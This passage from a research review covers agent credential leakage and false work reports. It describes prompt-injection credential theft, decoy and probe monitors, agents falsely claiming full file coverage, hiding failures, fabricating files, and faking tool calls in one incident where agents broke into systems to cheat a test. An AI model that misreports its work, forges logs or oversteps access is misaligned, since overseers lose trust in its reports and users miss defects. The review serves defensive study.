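The paper also reports that PRISM left 89.3% of outputs unmodified. If 71.2% of tasks would have leaked without PRISM, changing only 10.7% of outputs could not have stopped all those leaks, unless earlier interventions changed what the final agent wrote. The absence of observed leaks is encouraging, but the paper does not reliably establish how much harmless work PRISM interrupts.

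### Decoy keys and calibrated alarms

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) combines honeytokens, which are decoy credentials, with two other monitors. It addresses attacks that hide instructions in a web page or email the agent reads. If the agent obeys and sends out a credential, it may send one of the decoys.

The decoys have to look real. Chauhan and Revankar counted how often characters follow one another in real credentials of each type, then generated fake ones with similar patterns. They added random noise to the counts, which limits how much the decoys can reveal about any one real credential.

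Suppose the agent's context contains m real keys and k decoys, and the detector misses a leaked decoy with probability β. If the attacker picks one key at random, the chance of detection is:

P(detect) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

With two real keys, eight decoys and a 5% miss rate, this is 8/10 × 0.95 = 76%. Sixteen decoys would raise it to 84%, but adding more could never raise it above 95%.

In this model, the alarm sounds only when the attacker takes a decoy, so it misses the 20% of cases where the attacker takes a real key. When the alarm does sound, the company learns that an attack is under way and has a chance to replace its real keys before another attempt. The formula fails if anything in the context shows which key is real. Decoys are also much less useful against accidental leaks, because an agent that prints the payment key while explaining how to test a purchase is likely to print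 the real one.

Chauhan and Revankar set the alarm threshold with conformal calibration, which some fact checkers also use for single claims. The developer calibrates the threshold on harmless outputs, so the method limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed leaks. The limit holds only while new outputs resemble the calibration set, and they may stop doing so when the agent gets a new tool or a different kind of task.

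### Reading the model before it answers

Their second monitor is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a language model while the model processes a prompt. Before the model writes anything, the probe checks for signs that the model is about to reveal a credential. Other researchers use similar probes to look for lying.

The probe reads the model's activity at the end of the prompt, where the model has processed both the key and the request. Activity at the key itself cannot reflect a request that comes after it, because information in this kind of model flows only from earlier text to later text. For each layer in the last quarter of the model, the probe measures how far the activity is from the average for harmless prompts. A small neural network then uses these distances to determine whether to raise an alarm.

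Chauhan and Revankar compared the probe with detectors that read the model's output. The ranking score again shows how often a random attack looks more suspicious than a random harmless case:

| Detector | False-positive rate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Substring matching | 8% | 73% |
| Approximate text matching | 11% | 80% |
| Comparison of meaning | 9% | 90% |
| LlamaGuard | 18% | 85% |
| Activation probe | 1.5% | 99.8% |

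LlamaGuard is Meta's general safety classifier and was not designed to detect credentials. The 8% false alarm rate for substring matching is surprisingly high, since an exact search for a long planted key should almost never give a false alarm. In another of the paper's tests, a detector that searched for the planted decoys raised no false alarms, so the 8% may reflect looser matching.

Even the probe's 1.5% false-positive rate could be too high for a gate that stops messages automatically. If 20 of 10,000 messages contained leaks and the probe caught them all, only about 12% of the messages it stopped would be leaks.

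Chauhan and Revankar caution that these are laboratory results. They knew where the credentials were in each prompt, and they did not test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. The probe needs access to the model's internal activity, and companies that use a model through an online service usually do not have that access. The prototype also does not check the structured arguments that agents pass to tools, where agents often use credentials.

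### Adding up leakage over a conversation

An agent may reveal a secret gradually, with no single message containing enough to raise an alarm. Chauhan and Revankar's third monitor therefore keeps a running total for the conversation. After each turn, a trained scorer compares how well the output fits the real secret and how well it fits 16 alternatives. If s is the share of the total weight that the scorer gives to the real secret, the leakage for that turn in bits is:

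I = log₂(17 × s)

If the output reveals nothing, the real secret should get about 1/17 of the weight, which scores 0 bits. Twice that share scores 1 bit, and ten such turns would use up the 10-bit budget in the main test. The monitor starts removing suspicious text at 90% of the budget and blocks the output at 100%.

Ten bits is a small part of a typical key. The web shop's key, for example, has 16 random characters from a set of 64, or 96 bits, so ten bits is less than two characters. But for a four-digit PIN, ten bits would narrow 10,000 possibilities to about ten. The scorer can also underestimate how much has leaked, so the actual leak can exceed the budget.

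The researchers tested this monitor on 50 conversations they wrote themselves. Each had 20 turns, four to eight of which leaked a little. The monitor detected 90% of these conversations, on average at the ninth turn, and blocked no harmless conversations. LlamaGuard, which judged each turn separately, detected 12%, and honeytokens alone detected 6%. With only 50 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the monitor's detection rate is about 79% to 96%.

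The conversations it missed ended before the total reached the threshold. The monitor also cannot replace an ordinary scanner, because no single turn can score more than log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, even if the agent prints the whole key.

### Leaks outside the final answer

All these monitors can catch a leak only if they check the channel it passes through. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 1,000 office scenarios on five models from 2024, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. Each scenario included private records, such as diagnoses or salaries, and a short list of the details that the task required. The researchers counted a leak whenever an agent passed on a detail that was not on the list.

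| Channel | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |

With two agents, final answers leaked less often, but 41.7% of all runs had a clean final answer and a leak in a message or in memory. Since 68.9% of runs had a leak somewhere, a check of final answers alone would miss about 61% of the runs with leaks. The paper mistakenly describes the 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss.

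Most of these leaks reached only another agent in the same system, which is less serious than sending a record to a stranger. But in a smaller sample of scenarios, the agents also sent unnecessary private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of them, depending on the model.

In a separate test, filtering the final answer reduced leaks in it from 48% to 1%, but leaks between agents and in memory remained at 31%. A prototype that also filtered those internal channels cut their leak rate from 31.5% to 2.4%. It also lowered the share of tasks completed from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because agents sometimes needed the data it removed. Filtering keys should cause fewer failed tasks, since an agent rarely needs to see a key's characters to use the service it unlocks.

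### Keeping the key out of the model's context

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) showed in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* that a secret in a model's context can influence output that contains no copy of it. They recommend keeping credentials out of such contexts, which would remove the need for a gate to catch them in the output.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how this works for agents in a sandbox, a closed environment on the user's computer. In the web shop example, the steps would be:

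1. The developer stores the payment key outside the sandbox and names the payment company's domain as its permitted destination.
2. The agent receives only a placeholder.
3. When the agent contacts the payment company, a proxy outside the sandbox intercepts the request and inserts the real key.
4. The payment company replies, and the proxy passes the reply to the agent.

If the agent then prints "the key" in its completion message, it prints a useless placeholder. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar design, in which a proxy fetches credentials from a vault that neither the model's code nor the software running the agent can read. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for healthcare, the proxy also limits where the agent can send requests, how often it can send them, and how large they can be. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy within those limits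 but cannot copy the key.

Isolation also raises the chance of detecting a stolen key in Chauhan and Revankar's formula from 76% to 95%, because m is zero when the context holds no real keys. The remaining 5% are decoys whose theft goes undetected, and these are useless to the attacker.

A proxy can prevent some of the mistakes in *CredLeakBench* too. Docker's proxy inserts a key only for approved domains and only over an encrypted connection, so it would not add one to a request to a misspelled or unencrypted address. However, it inserts custom secrets only into request headers, so it would need an extension to handle passwords typed into login forms, which are sent in the request body.

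Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a proxy of this kind that their own company sells. A program in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub without holding a key. The researchers also searched the program's environment and files for credentials, and sent requests to three services that repeat whatever they receive. None of these checks revealed the key. The successful GitHub request was essential because a sandbox with no network connection would also have revealed no key. All 16 checks gave the expected result, but they were hand-picked, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the proxy fails.

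Another connection in the same test failed because the proxy put the key in the wrong part of the request, but nothing leaked.

Isolation does not stop an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to use. An agent that never sees the payment key may still be able to refund every customer. Kenney and colleagues rated the danger of a connection with excessive permissions at 20 out of 25 without their proxy and 15 with it. These ratings are their own judgements, but the small difference makes sense because hiding a key does not limit what the agent can do with it. They recommend narrow permissions, fixed rules that run outside the model and check each action, and human approval for actions such as transfers and deletions.

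Keys can still reach the model by other routes. A user may paste one into the chat, or the agent may open an old settings file that contains one, as in Tapwal and colleagues' experiment. A service may repeat the key in an error message. Docker's proxy masks custom secrets that it recognizes in replies, but Docker warns that the proxy cannot recognize every altered form. So a company that isolates its keys still needs to remove them from files that agents can read, and to keep an output gate for any that remain.

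## Experiments that compare an agent's report with its actions

Testers can recognize a leaked key because they planted it, but to recognize a false work report they need a reliable record of what the agent did. Researchers have checked reports against the action log, faults they deliberately put into the agent's tools, and the state of a database after the agent finished.

### File reviews that agents could have finished

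*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test that compares an agent's report with the log of its actions. An agent overclaims if it reports work that the log shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This counts as overclaiming whether or not the agent meant to mislead, and regardless of how good its work was.

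In each of the five tasks, an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. Three collections are code: a billing service that needs a security audit (100 files), a company's cloud infrastructure (100) and a payments service that may be ready for release (221). The other two are 240 mathematical proofs that need signing off and 519 documents from a software team's backlog. The researchers planted between one and four defects in each collection and tested twelve models, eight commercial and four open-weight. They broke no tools and withheld no files, and every collection fitted within the context windows of the commercial models.

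The twelve models did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs. A program then searched each log for text from the files and counted a file as touched if the agent or one of its subagents had received at least one line that appears in no other file. If any file was untouched, another language model compared the agent's final message and brief with the list of touched and untouched files.

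Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In those incomplete reviews:

- 409 agents (52.8%) falsely claimed full coverage.
- 213 agents (27.5%) did not mention the gap.
- 152 agents (19.6%) admitted it.

Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and unmentioned gaps as misleading. By that definition, 80.4% of incomplete reviews were misleading, or 55% of all runs. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

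The judge model was consistent, though this does not show that its verdicts were correct. When the researchers ran it eight times on each incomplete review, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the reviews. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap.

The rates also cannot be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. Records of real sessions are a better source for that estimate.

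### Misleading by claim and by silence

Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 each misled the user in about 76% of their incomplete reviews. Fable 5 nearly always did so by making a false claim, while Grok-4.6 usually did not mention the gap.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | False claims | Unmentioned gaps | Admissions | False claims as a share of misleading reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 100% |
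| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 61% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 38% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 13% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 | 66% |

The last column, calculated from the counts, is the highest recall possible for a gate that only looks for false statements about coverage. Such a gate could catch nearly all of Fable 5's misleading reports, but at most 8 of Grok-4.6's 62. A company that switched from Fable 5 to Grok-4.6 and kept the same gate could therefore miss most misleading reports.

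A report can also mislead when every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6-terra opened 136 of the 221 files in the payments service and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". The statement was true, but an agent can compile a file without seeing its text. A gate that checked each statement against the log would find support for all of them.

To catch such an omission, a gate has to start from the request instead of the message. It could list the files the user asked the agent to review, remove those that appear in the log, and check whether the message mentions the rest. This works for a file review because the request determines which files are on the list. It would be much harder for a request such as "make sure the login page is secure", which does not specify what the agent has to examine.

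### Whether a good review has to read everything

A reviewer can do good work without opening every file. For example, a single search may show whether a repository contains hard-coded passwords. The test allows for this by counting a file as touched if a search returns even one line from it. The prompts also asked agents to report the scope of their review, so an agent that chose to review a sample of files needed only to say so.

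In one of the proof reviews, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and identified the groups they came from. It called the 113 unread proofs in the largest group "the main gap in what I'm telling you". The judge counted this as an admission that it had not read every proof.

Some false claims also pass under the lenient rule. GPT-5.6-sol received text from all 240 proofs, but only 57% of their lines, and reported that it had read every one. The test counts this as a complete review. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

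The objection is stronger against counting silence as misleading, because some readers may not assume full coverage from a short brief. But the users had asked about scope, so an agent that didn't mention the gap gave them an incomplete answer. Without the silent cases, agents still made false claims in more than half of the incomplete reviews.

### Defects behind the false claims

Claude Fable 5 said it had read all 100 infrastructure files after opening only 78. One of the 22 unopened files contained the planted defect, a fraud alarm with its response switched off, so a user who relied on the false claim could have missed it.

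| Agent's coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Untouched files, false claim of full coverage | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Untouched files, gap not mentioned | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Untouched files, gap admitted | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. The unread text therefore explains most of the difference, and the comparison does not show that a false claim itself makes a review worse.

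Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most defects, partly because many were reviewing proofs, where the errors were harder to find. Their users at least knew the review was incomplete.

In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited dividing the work among subagents. Requiring subagents raised the share of defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6% and reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. It did not make agents more open about the remaining gaps, and the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs because fewer reviews were incomplete, so a gate would have fewer false reports to catch.

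### Tasks that the testers blocked

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, made success impossible instead of waiting for agents to cut corners. Let g be the user's goal, τ the log of the run and R the final report. A function Φ returns 1 if the evidence it receives indicates success and 0 if it does not. An agent deceives the user, in their terms, if:

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

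Under this definition, an agent's report indicates success while the log shows failure. Like OverclaimBench's definition, it does not address intent. The researchers gave eleven models 200 tasks with five kinds of obstacle, and a judge model checked whether each agent had disclosed the problem.

| Obstacle | Problem not disclosed, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
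| The file does not contain the answer | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is next to it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

The third row counts only agents that answered from the similar file without saying so. When the file to download did not exist, agents in 45% of runs made one up and saved it under the requested name without indicating that it was synthetic. A gate that checked only whether the file had been saved would pass these reports.

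Many of the tasks required the agent to pick one of several options or return only a data structure, which left no obvious place to report a failure. For three models that often hid problems, removing this requirement cut the rate of undisclosed failures from 88–95% to 48–73%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual cut the rate from 64–83% to 25–50%.

An output format can include a way to report failure. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools failed stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut this rate to about a tenth. The sentence also gave agents a fixed phrase for reporting failure, which a gate can find with a regular expression. None of the nine prompts from production frameworks that the researchers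 audited told agents what to do when a tool fails.

### Checking the final state

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied failures that the testers did not cause. In 9,876 recorded runs of simulated customer service, a program compared the final database with the correct result. The two did not match in 1,730 runs. Advani classified 616 of these failures (35.6%) as false successes because the agent's last message contained a phrase such as "has been processed" and no sign of failure or handover.

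This rule can mislabel a true report. If an agent pays a refund that the company's policy forbids, the database ends up in the wrong state, but the agent's statement that the refund "has been processed" is true. Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them.

In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, agents record either "success" or "fail" in a database, so their claims can be identified without relying on phrases. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded result. This figure excludes two agent designs that always record success when they finish. All the models were older ones, such as GPT-4o.

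The experiments' headline rates are hard to compare, because they have different denominators and only some of them count silence:

| Experiment | Runs in the denominator | Silence counted? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench | Reviews with untouched files | yes | 80.4% |
| Broken file-reading tool | All runs | yes | 62.5% |
| Customer service | Failed runs | no | 35.6% |
| AppWorld | Failed runs with a recorded result | no | 75.8% |

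A gate also checks successful runs. The 616 false successes were 6.2% of all the customer-service runs. If every successful agent also claimed success, about 7% of the claims would be false. A gate that caught 90% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones would then have a precision of only about 40%.

The rate also varied by service. False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check and change settings too. An independent check may discourage false reports, as Advani suggests, but only telecom had one, and it differed from the other services in many ways.

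### Errors that the log does not reveal

An agent may also repeat a falsehood that came from one of its tools. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks. Agents flagged explicit tool errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%, as cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

Kraishan placed a layer of software between the agent and its tools. In each trial with a fault, this layer caused one of four problems: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a result in the right format with the wrong content. To make the content wrong, the layer might change a number by 20% to 60% or remove an item from a list. Another language model then read what the agent wrote immediately after the result and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

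| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

The last row shows that agents sometimes reported a problem when nothing had gone wrong. If they raised false alarms equally often in the trials with wrong values, they noticed the wrong value itself in only about 44% of those trials. A prompt that told agents to check every result did not help. One pair of models flagged 59.6% of the wrong values with the prompt and 60.6% without it.

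These figures cover whether agents noticed a fault, not whether they told the user about it. In the blocked tasks, Guo and colleagues found logs in which an agent noted "Dose found: None" and then gave the user a specific dose. A gate that compares the answer with the log can catch this, because the log records that the search found nothing.

A gate that compares the agent's message with the tool log cannot catch a wrong value that the agent copies correctly from the log. Suppose a web shop's payment tool reports a refund of $40 when the actual refund was $30. The agent's message matches the log, so the gate passes it. To find the error, the gate needs a second source, such as the payment company's own record. Kraishan recommends checking values when they enter the agent's context, before the agent can act on them.

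However, the log often contains contradicting evidence. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, evidence against the mistake appeared before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, an agent had received the evidence but either did not mention it or acknowledged it and carried on. A language model made these annotations, and the researchers did not measure how often it agreed with human readers. They studied only failed runs, so the results do not show how often a gate that checks for contradictions would interrupt successful work.

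### Rewards that ignore the report

Training may be one cause of false reports. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times and a verifier scores each attempt. One common method makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that scored above the group's average.

Suppose an agent is trained on the web shop task, but the tool that runs the tests is broken. The agent repairs the login page in all four attempts. In two of them it admits that it could not run the tests, and in the other two it claims that they all passed. If the verifier only checks the login page, every attempt scores 1, which is also the average, so the training does not favour honesty. If the verifier checks for the words "all tests pass" in the message, the honest attempts score 0 and the false ones score 1. The average is 0.5, so the training makes the false claim more likely.

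Verifiers sometimes give faulty rewards in practice. In *EnvOpt*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, build training tasks for smaller models. Some of Codex's verifiers gave rewards that did not reflect whether the model had met the task's requirements. The researchers' own system added a separate reviewing agent, which in one case study corrected a verifier to reward only complete and authorized results. They measured how well the trained models used tools, so their results do not show whether better verifiers also make reports more honest.

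Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for the overclaiming they observed. Graders may reward a convincing summary because they cannot tell whether the agent did the work. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, and training never separated finishing a task from saying it was finished. Agents' reports would then differ from their actions only on longer or more tedious work. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

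According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave the first explanation for false claims by its o3 model and responded by training later models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. This seems to have helped in some situations. In the blocked tasks, GPT-5 disclosed the problem every time the file to download did not exist. But it failed to disclose a broken file-reading tool in 62.5% of runs and a missing download tool in 72.5%. In OverclaimBench, which had no impossible tasks, the newer GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Confession training instead rewards honesty in a separate second output.

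### What the laboratories measure

The laboratories also track the problem in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Smyth and colleagues note that the cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Such a score is useful to a gate designer only if the card also defines a false claim, states whether silence counts as one, and specifies which runs are in the denominator.

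Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 also reports that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. A gate that reads only the main agent's log would find a subagent's message supporting the claim but no record of the subagent's work. The gate therefore also needs the subagents' logs, which Smyth and colleagues had to collect separately because the coding tools store them in different ways.

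A complete log isn't useful if the agent can forge it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their logs. Smyth and colleagues report that METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A gate that accepted those entries as genuine would have passed false reports as supported.

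## Leaks and false reports in real use

Records from real projects can show how agents leak keys and misreport their work, but they include only the faults that a scanner, developer or researcher noticed.

### Secrets in public code

According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), public code on GitHub gained 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian made the count with its own scanner and sells such scanners, so it has a commercial interest in a large number. In the 2023 comparison by Basak and colleagues, its scanner ggshield had a precision of 19%. For the new report, GitGuardian used an improved model to remove likely false alarms and reprocessed its data back to 2021. It reports that the model's precision was about 99% in internal tests.

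The increase reflects the growth of GitHub. Public commits rose by 43% to 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. GitHub runs its own output gate, Push Protection, which blocks some common kinds of key before they become public, so GitGuardian's count covers only the leaks that this gate did not stop. New key formats are a weak point because protection takes time to cover a new provider. GitGuardian gives the example of the AI company DeepSeek, for which it found 113,000 keys.

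GitGuardian also examined commits that named Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author. It reports a leak rate of 3.2% for these commits and 1.5% for all public commits. It describes this as a doubling for "AI-assisted code", but the 3.2% covers only Claude Code.

GitGuardian describes these rates as the share of commits that contain a secret, but they are probably secrets per 100 commits, since 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits is also 1.5%. A single commit with ten keys would then count ten times. The 3.2% yearly rate for Claude Code commits also conflicts with GitGuardian's monthly figures, because it is higher than the rate in the peak month, August, which was 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (3.1%). By December, the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for human commits. December had roughly a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits, so the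 monthly figures imply a yearly average of at most about 2.7%.

The comparison does not show that Claude Code causes leaks. From April, its commits were on average about twice as long as human ones, so the number of secrets per line may have been similar. Developers who use an agent may also work on different projects, such as new applications that connect to many services. The co-author line does not show whether the agent or the developer put the key in the code, and GitGuardian stresses that the developer controls what goes into a commit. GitGuardian notes that the decline after August fits the release of a new Claude model, but the decline had already begun when that model came out in late September. The users also changed as monthly Claude Code commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

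A gate that checks only code would miss many leaks. Of the internal incidents that GitGuardian recorded in 2025, 28% occurred only in messaging and task-tracking tools such as Slack and Jira. GitGuardian rated 57% of these incidents as critical, compared with 44% of those found only in code. Preventing leaks also matters because many are not fixed afterwards. When GitGuardian retested keys that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

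### How many flagged secrets were genuine

GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in settings files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Some of the others may work too, because GitGuardian has no way to test many kinds of key.

*Trust but Verify?*, a poster by Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, studied 4,022 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) by coding agents. Two language models read the lines added to high-risk files, such as deployment settings and shell scripts, and the researchers kept every problem that either model flagged. Of the 272 flagged secrets that they labelled, 74 were genuine.

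Humans had introduced 50 of these 74 secrets and agents 24, so secrets from agents were found in at most 0.6% of the pull requests. The true share could be higher, because the models read only some of the files and may have missed secrets in those. When checked against human labels for all kinds of security problem, the models found 78% of the labeled problems.

Sakib and colleagues report that reviewers and security tools missed 60 (81%) of the genuine secrets. But they label the same 60 as "silently removed" in their diagram, so someone may have noticed some and deleted them without comment.

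*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* studied a random sample of 17,022 skills from a public marketplace. The researchers searched the files for signs of a leak, then ran the 3,156 suspicious skills with fake keys, both in normal use and with an attacker's instructions hidden in the content the skills read. In these runs, 1,427 skills did something that looked like a leak. Three reviewers compared the behaviour of each of these skills with its description and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the sample.

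| Source of the flagged items | Flagged | Confirmed | Share | Test for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP settings files | 24,008 secrets | 2,117 | 8.8% | The key worked |
| Agents' pull requests | 272 secrets | 74 | 27% | Researchers judged the secret genuine |
| Agent skills | 1,427 skills | 520 | 36% | Reviewers judged the exposure unnecessary or malicious |

These shares are hard to compare because the tests differed, but in each case most flags did not lead to a confirmed leak. One reason is that, of the 1,099 skills that repeatedly sent credentials in normal use but resisted the attack, 907 were only using a key as their descriptions said they would. A gate that blocked every outgoing credential would have stopped all 907 from working.

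Of the 520 confirmed skills, 437 were the work of careless developers and 83 were malicious. Programs that printed or logged a credential caused 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the carelessly written skills. The researchers therefore recommend that agent software remove credentials from printed output before the model reads it. A gate on the final message would act too late to keep the credential out of the model's context.

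The 3.1% figure counts every skill equally, no matter how many people install it. The researchers also report that 72% of the skills with keys written into their files showed signs of AI-assisted development. Without the same figure for skills that had no such keys, the 72% does not show that AI assistance makes this mistake more likely.

### False reports that developers challenged

The best field evidence on how agents report their work comes from developers who publish records of their sessions with coding agents. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories and looked for points where a developer objected to something the agent had done. A language model extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, then discarded those that the quoted messages did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged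 93% genuine.

The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes (about 3,600), usually by announcing success too early. The percentage is a share of developers' complaints, not of all sessions or reports. A developer who believes a false "all tests pass" has no reason to complain, so the most convincing false reports are missing from the data.

False reports made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints of all kinds became less frequent per developer message. This doesn't necessarily mean false reports became more common, because their share would also rise if coding errors declined faster than false reports did. A change in tools may also explain part of the rise. False reports made up 27% of the episodes in command-line tools and 20% in code editors, and command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months. When Tang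 and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, neither showed a statistically significant increase in the share of false reports.

Across all types of episode, most only wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust, while 8.5% damaged the code or another system. Among episodes with a recorded ending, the agent corrected itself without being told in only 3%. The method biases this figure downward because it excludes cases where the agent corrected itself before the developer objected.

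Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined some of these complaints more closely. They call a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the agent's records support. From the complaints about false reports, they selected those in which the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They could classify 339 such claims:

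| Kind of error | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reports that all changes are in place, but some controls on the page are unchanged |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reports 14 pending tasks, but the directory lists 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | The agent presents one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
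| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reports a new fix as "deployed and healthy" after a health check on an older version |

The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims contain two kinds of error.

In one case of overstated success, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork. The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. After another push that did not help, the agent found the mistake and pushed the changes to the right branch.

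The tests and the push were both real, so a gate that checked the log only for those two entries would have accepted "Done". To catch the error, the gate would have had to check on GitHub which commit the pull request contained.

Developers may be more likely to notice a missing feature than a wrong explanation, so overstated success may make up less than 69.3% of all unfaithful claims. The same selection affects estimates of repair effort. In the admitted cases, the median follow-up took three further messages from the developer and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity, but nobody can measure the consequences of errors that developers never found.

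### Reports sampled at random

To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues also drew 500 sessions at random, whether or not the developer had complained. They took one report from each session where they could and kept 435 that described work on a task. One researcher compared each report's claims with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another checked the labels.

They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. OverclaimBench counted 55% of its runs as misleading, but its tasks were unusually long and it also counted gaps that the agent did not mention.

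An unfaithful claim can be minor. In one report, an agent said a list had "infinite scroll", but users had to press a button to load more entries. The 37.24% figure therefore does not measure how many reports would have led a developer to accept unfinished work. It could also be too low, because the researchers kept reports in the total even when they could not tell from the records whether some claims were true.

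The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions whose developers agreed to share them. These developers are early adopters working in public repositories, and the collection may lack sessions whose results the developers abandoned. The same collection supplied more than a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied and all of those in the comparison by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. The three studies therefore do not independently confirm each other. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the collection's sessions, so the results may not hold for other agents.

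### What reports leave out

Even an accurate report describes only a small part of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' plans, action logs and final reports across 5,851 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

A developer who reads only the report learns little about how the agent reached its result. When a language model tried to reconstruct from the report alone how many actions of each type the agent had taken, its average F1 was only 20%. These omissions are not a fault in themselves, because a summary has to leave things out. But reports were almost as complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code as in other sessions, so a detailed report is not a reliable sign of good work.

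The researchers also tested whether reports follow the agent's plan when its actions do not. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running a command. LCS(R, P) is the length of the longest sequence of types that appears in the same order in both the report and the plan, although other actions may come in between. With |R| as the number of actions in the report, their index is:

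LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Suppose the web shop's agent plans to read the login code, edit it and run the tests. It skips the tests but reports all three steps. All three reported steps are in the plan but only two are in the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

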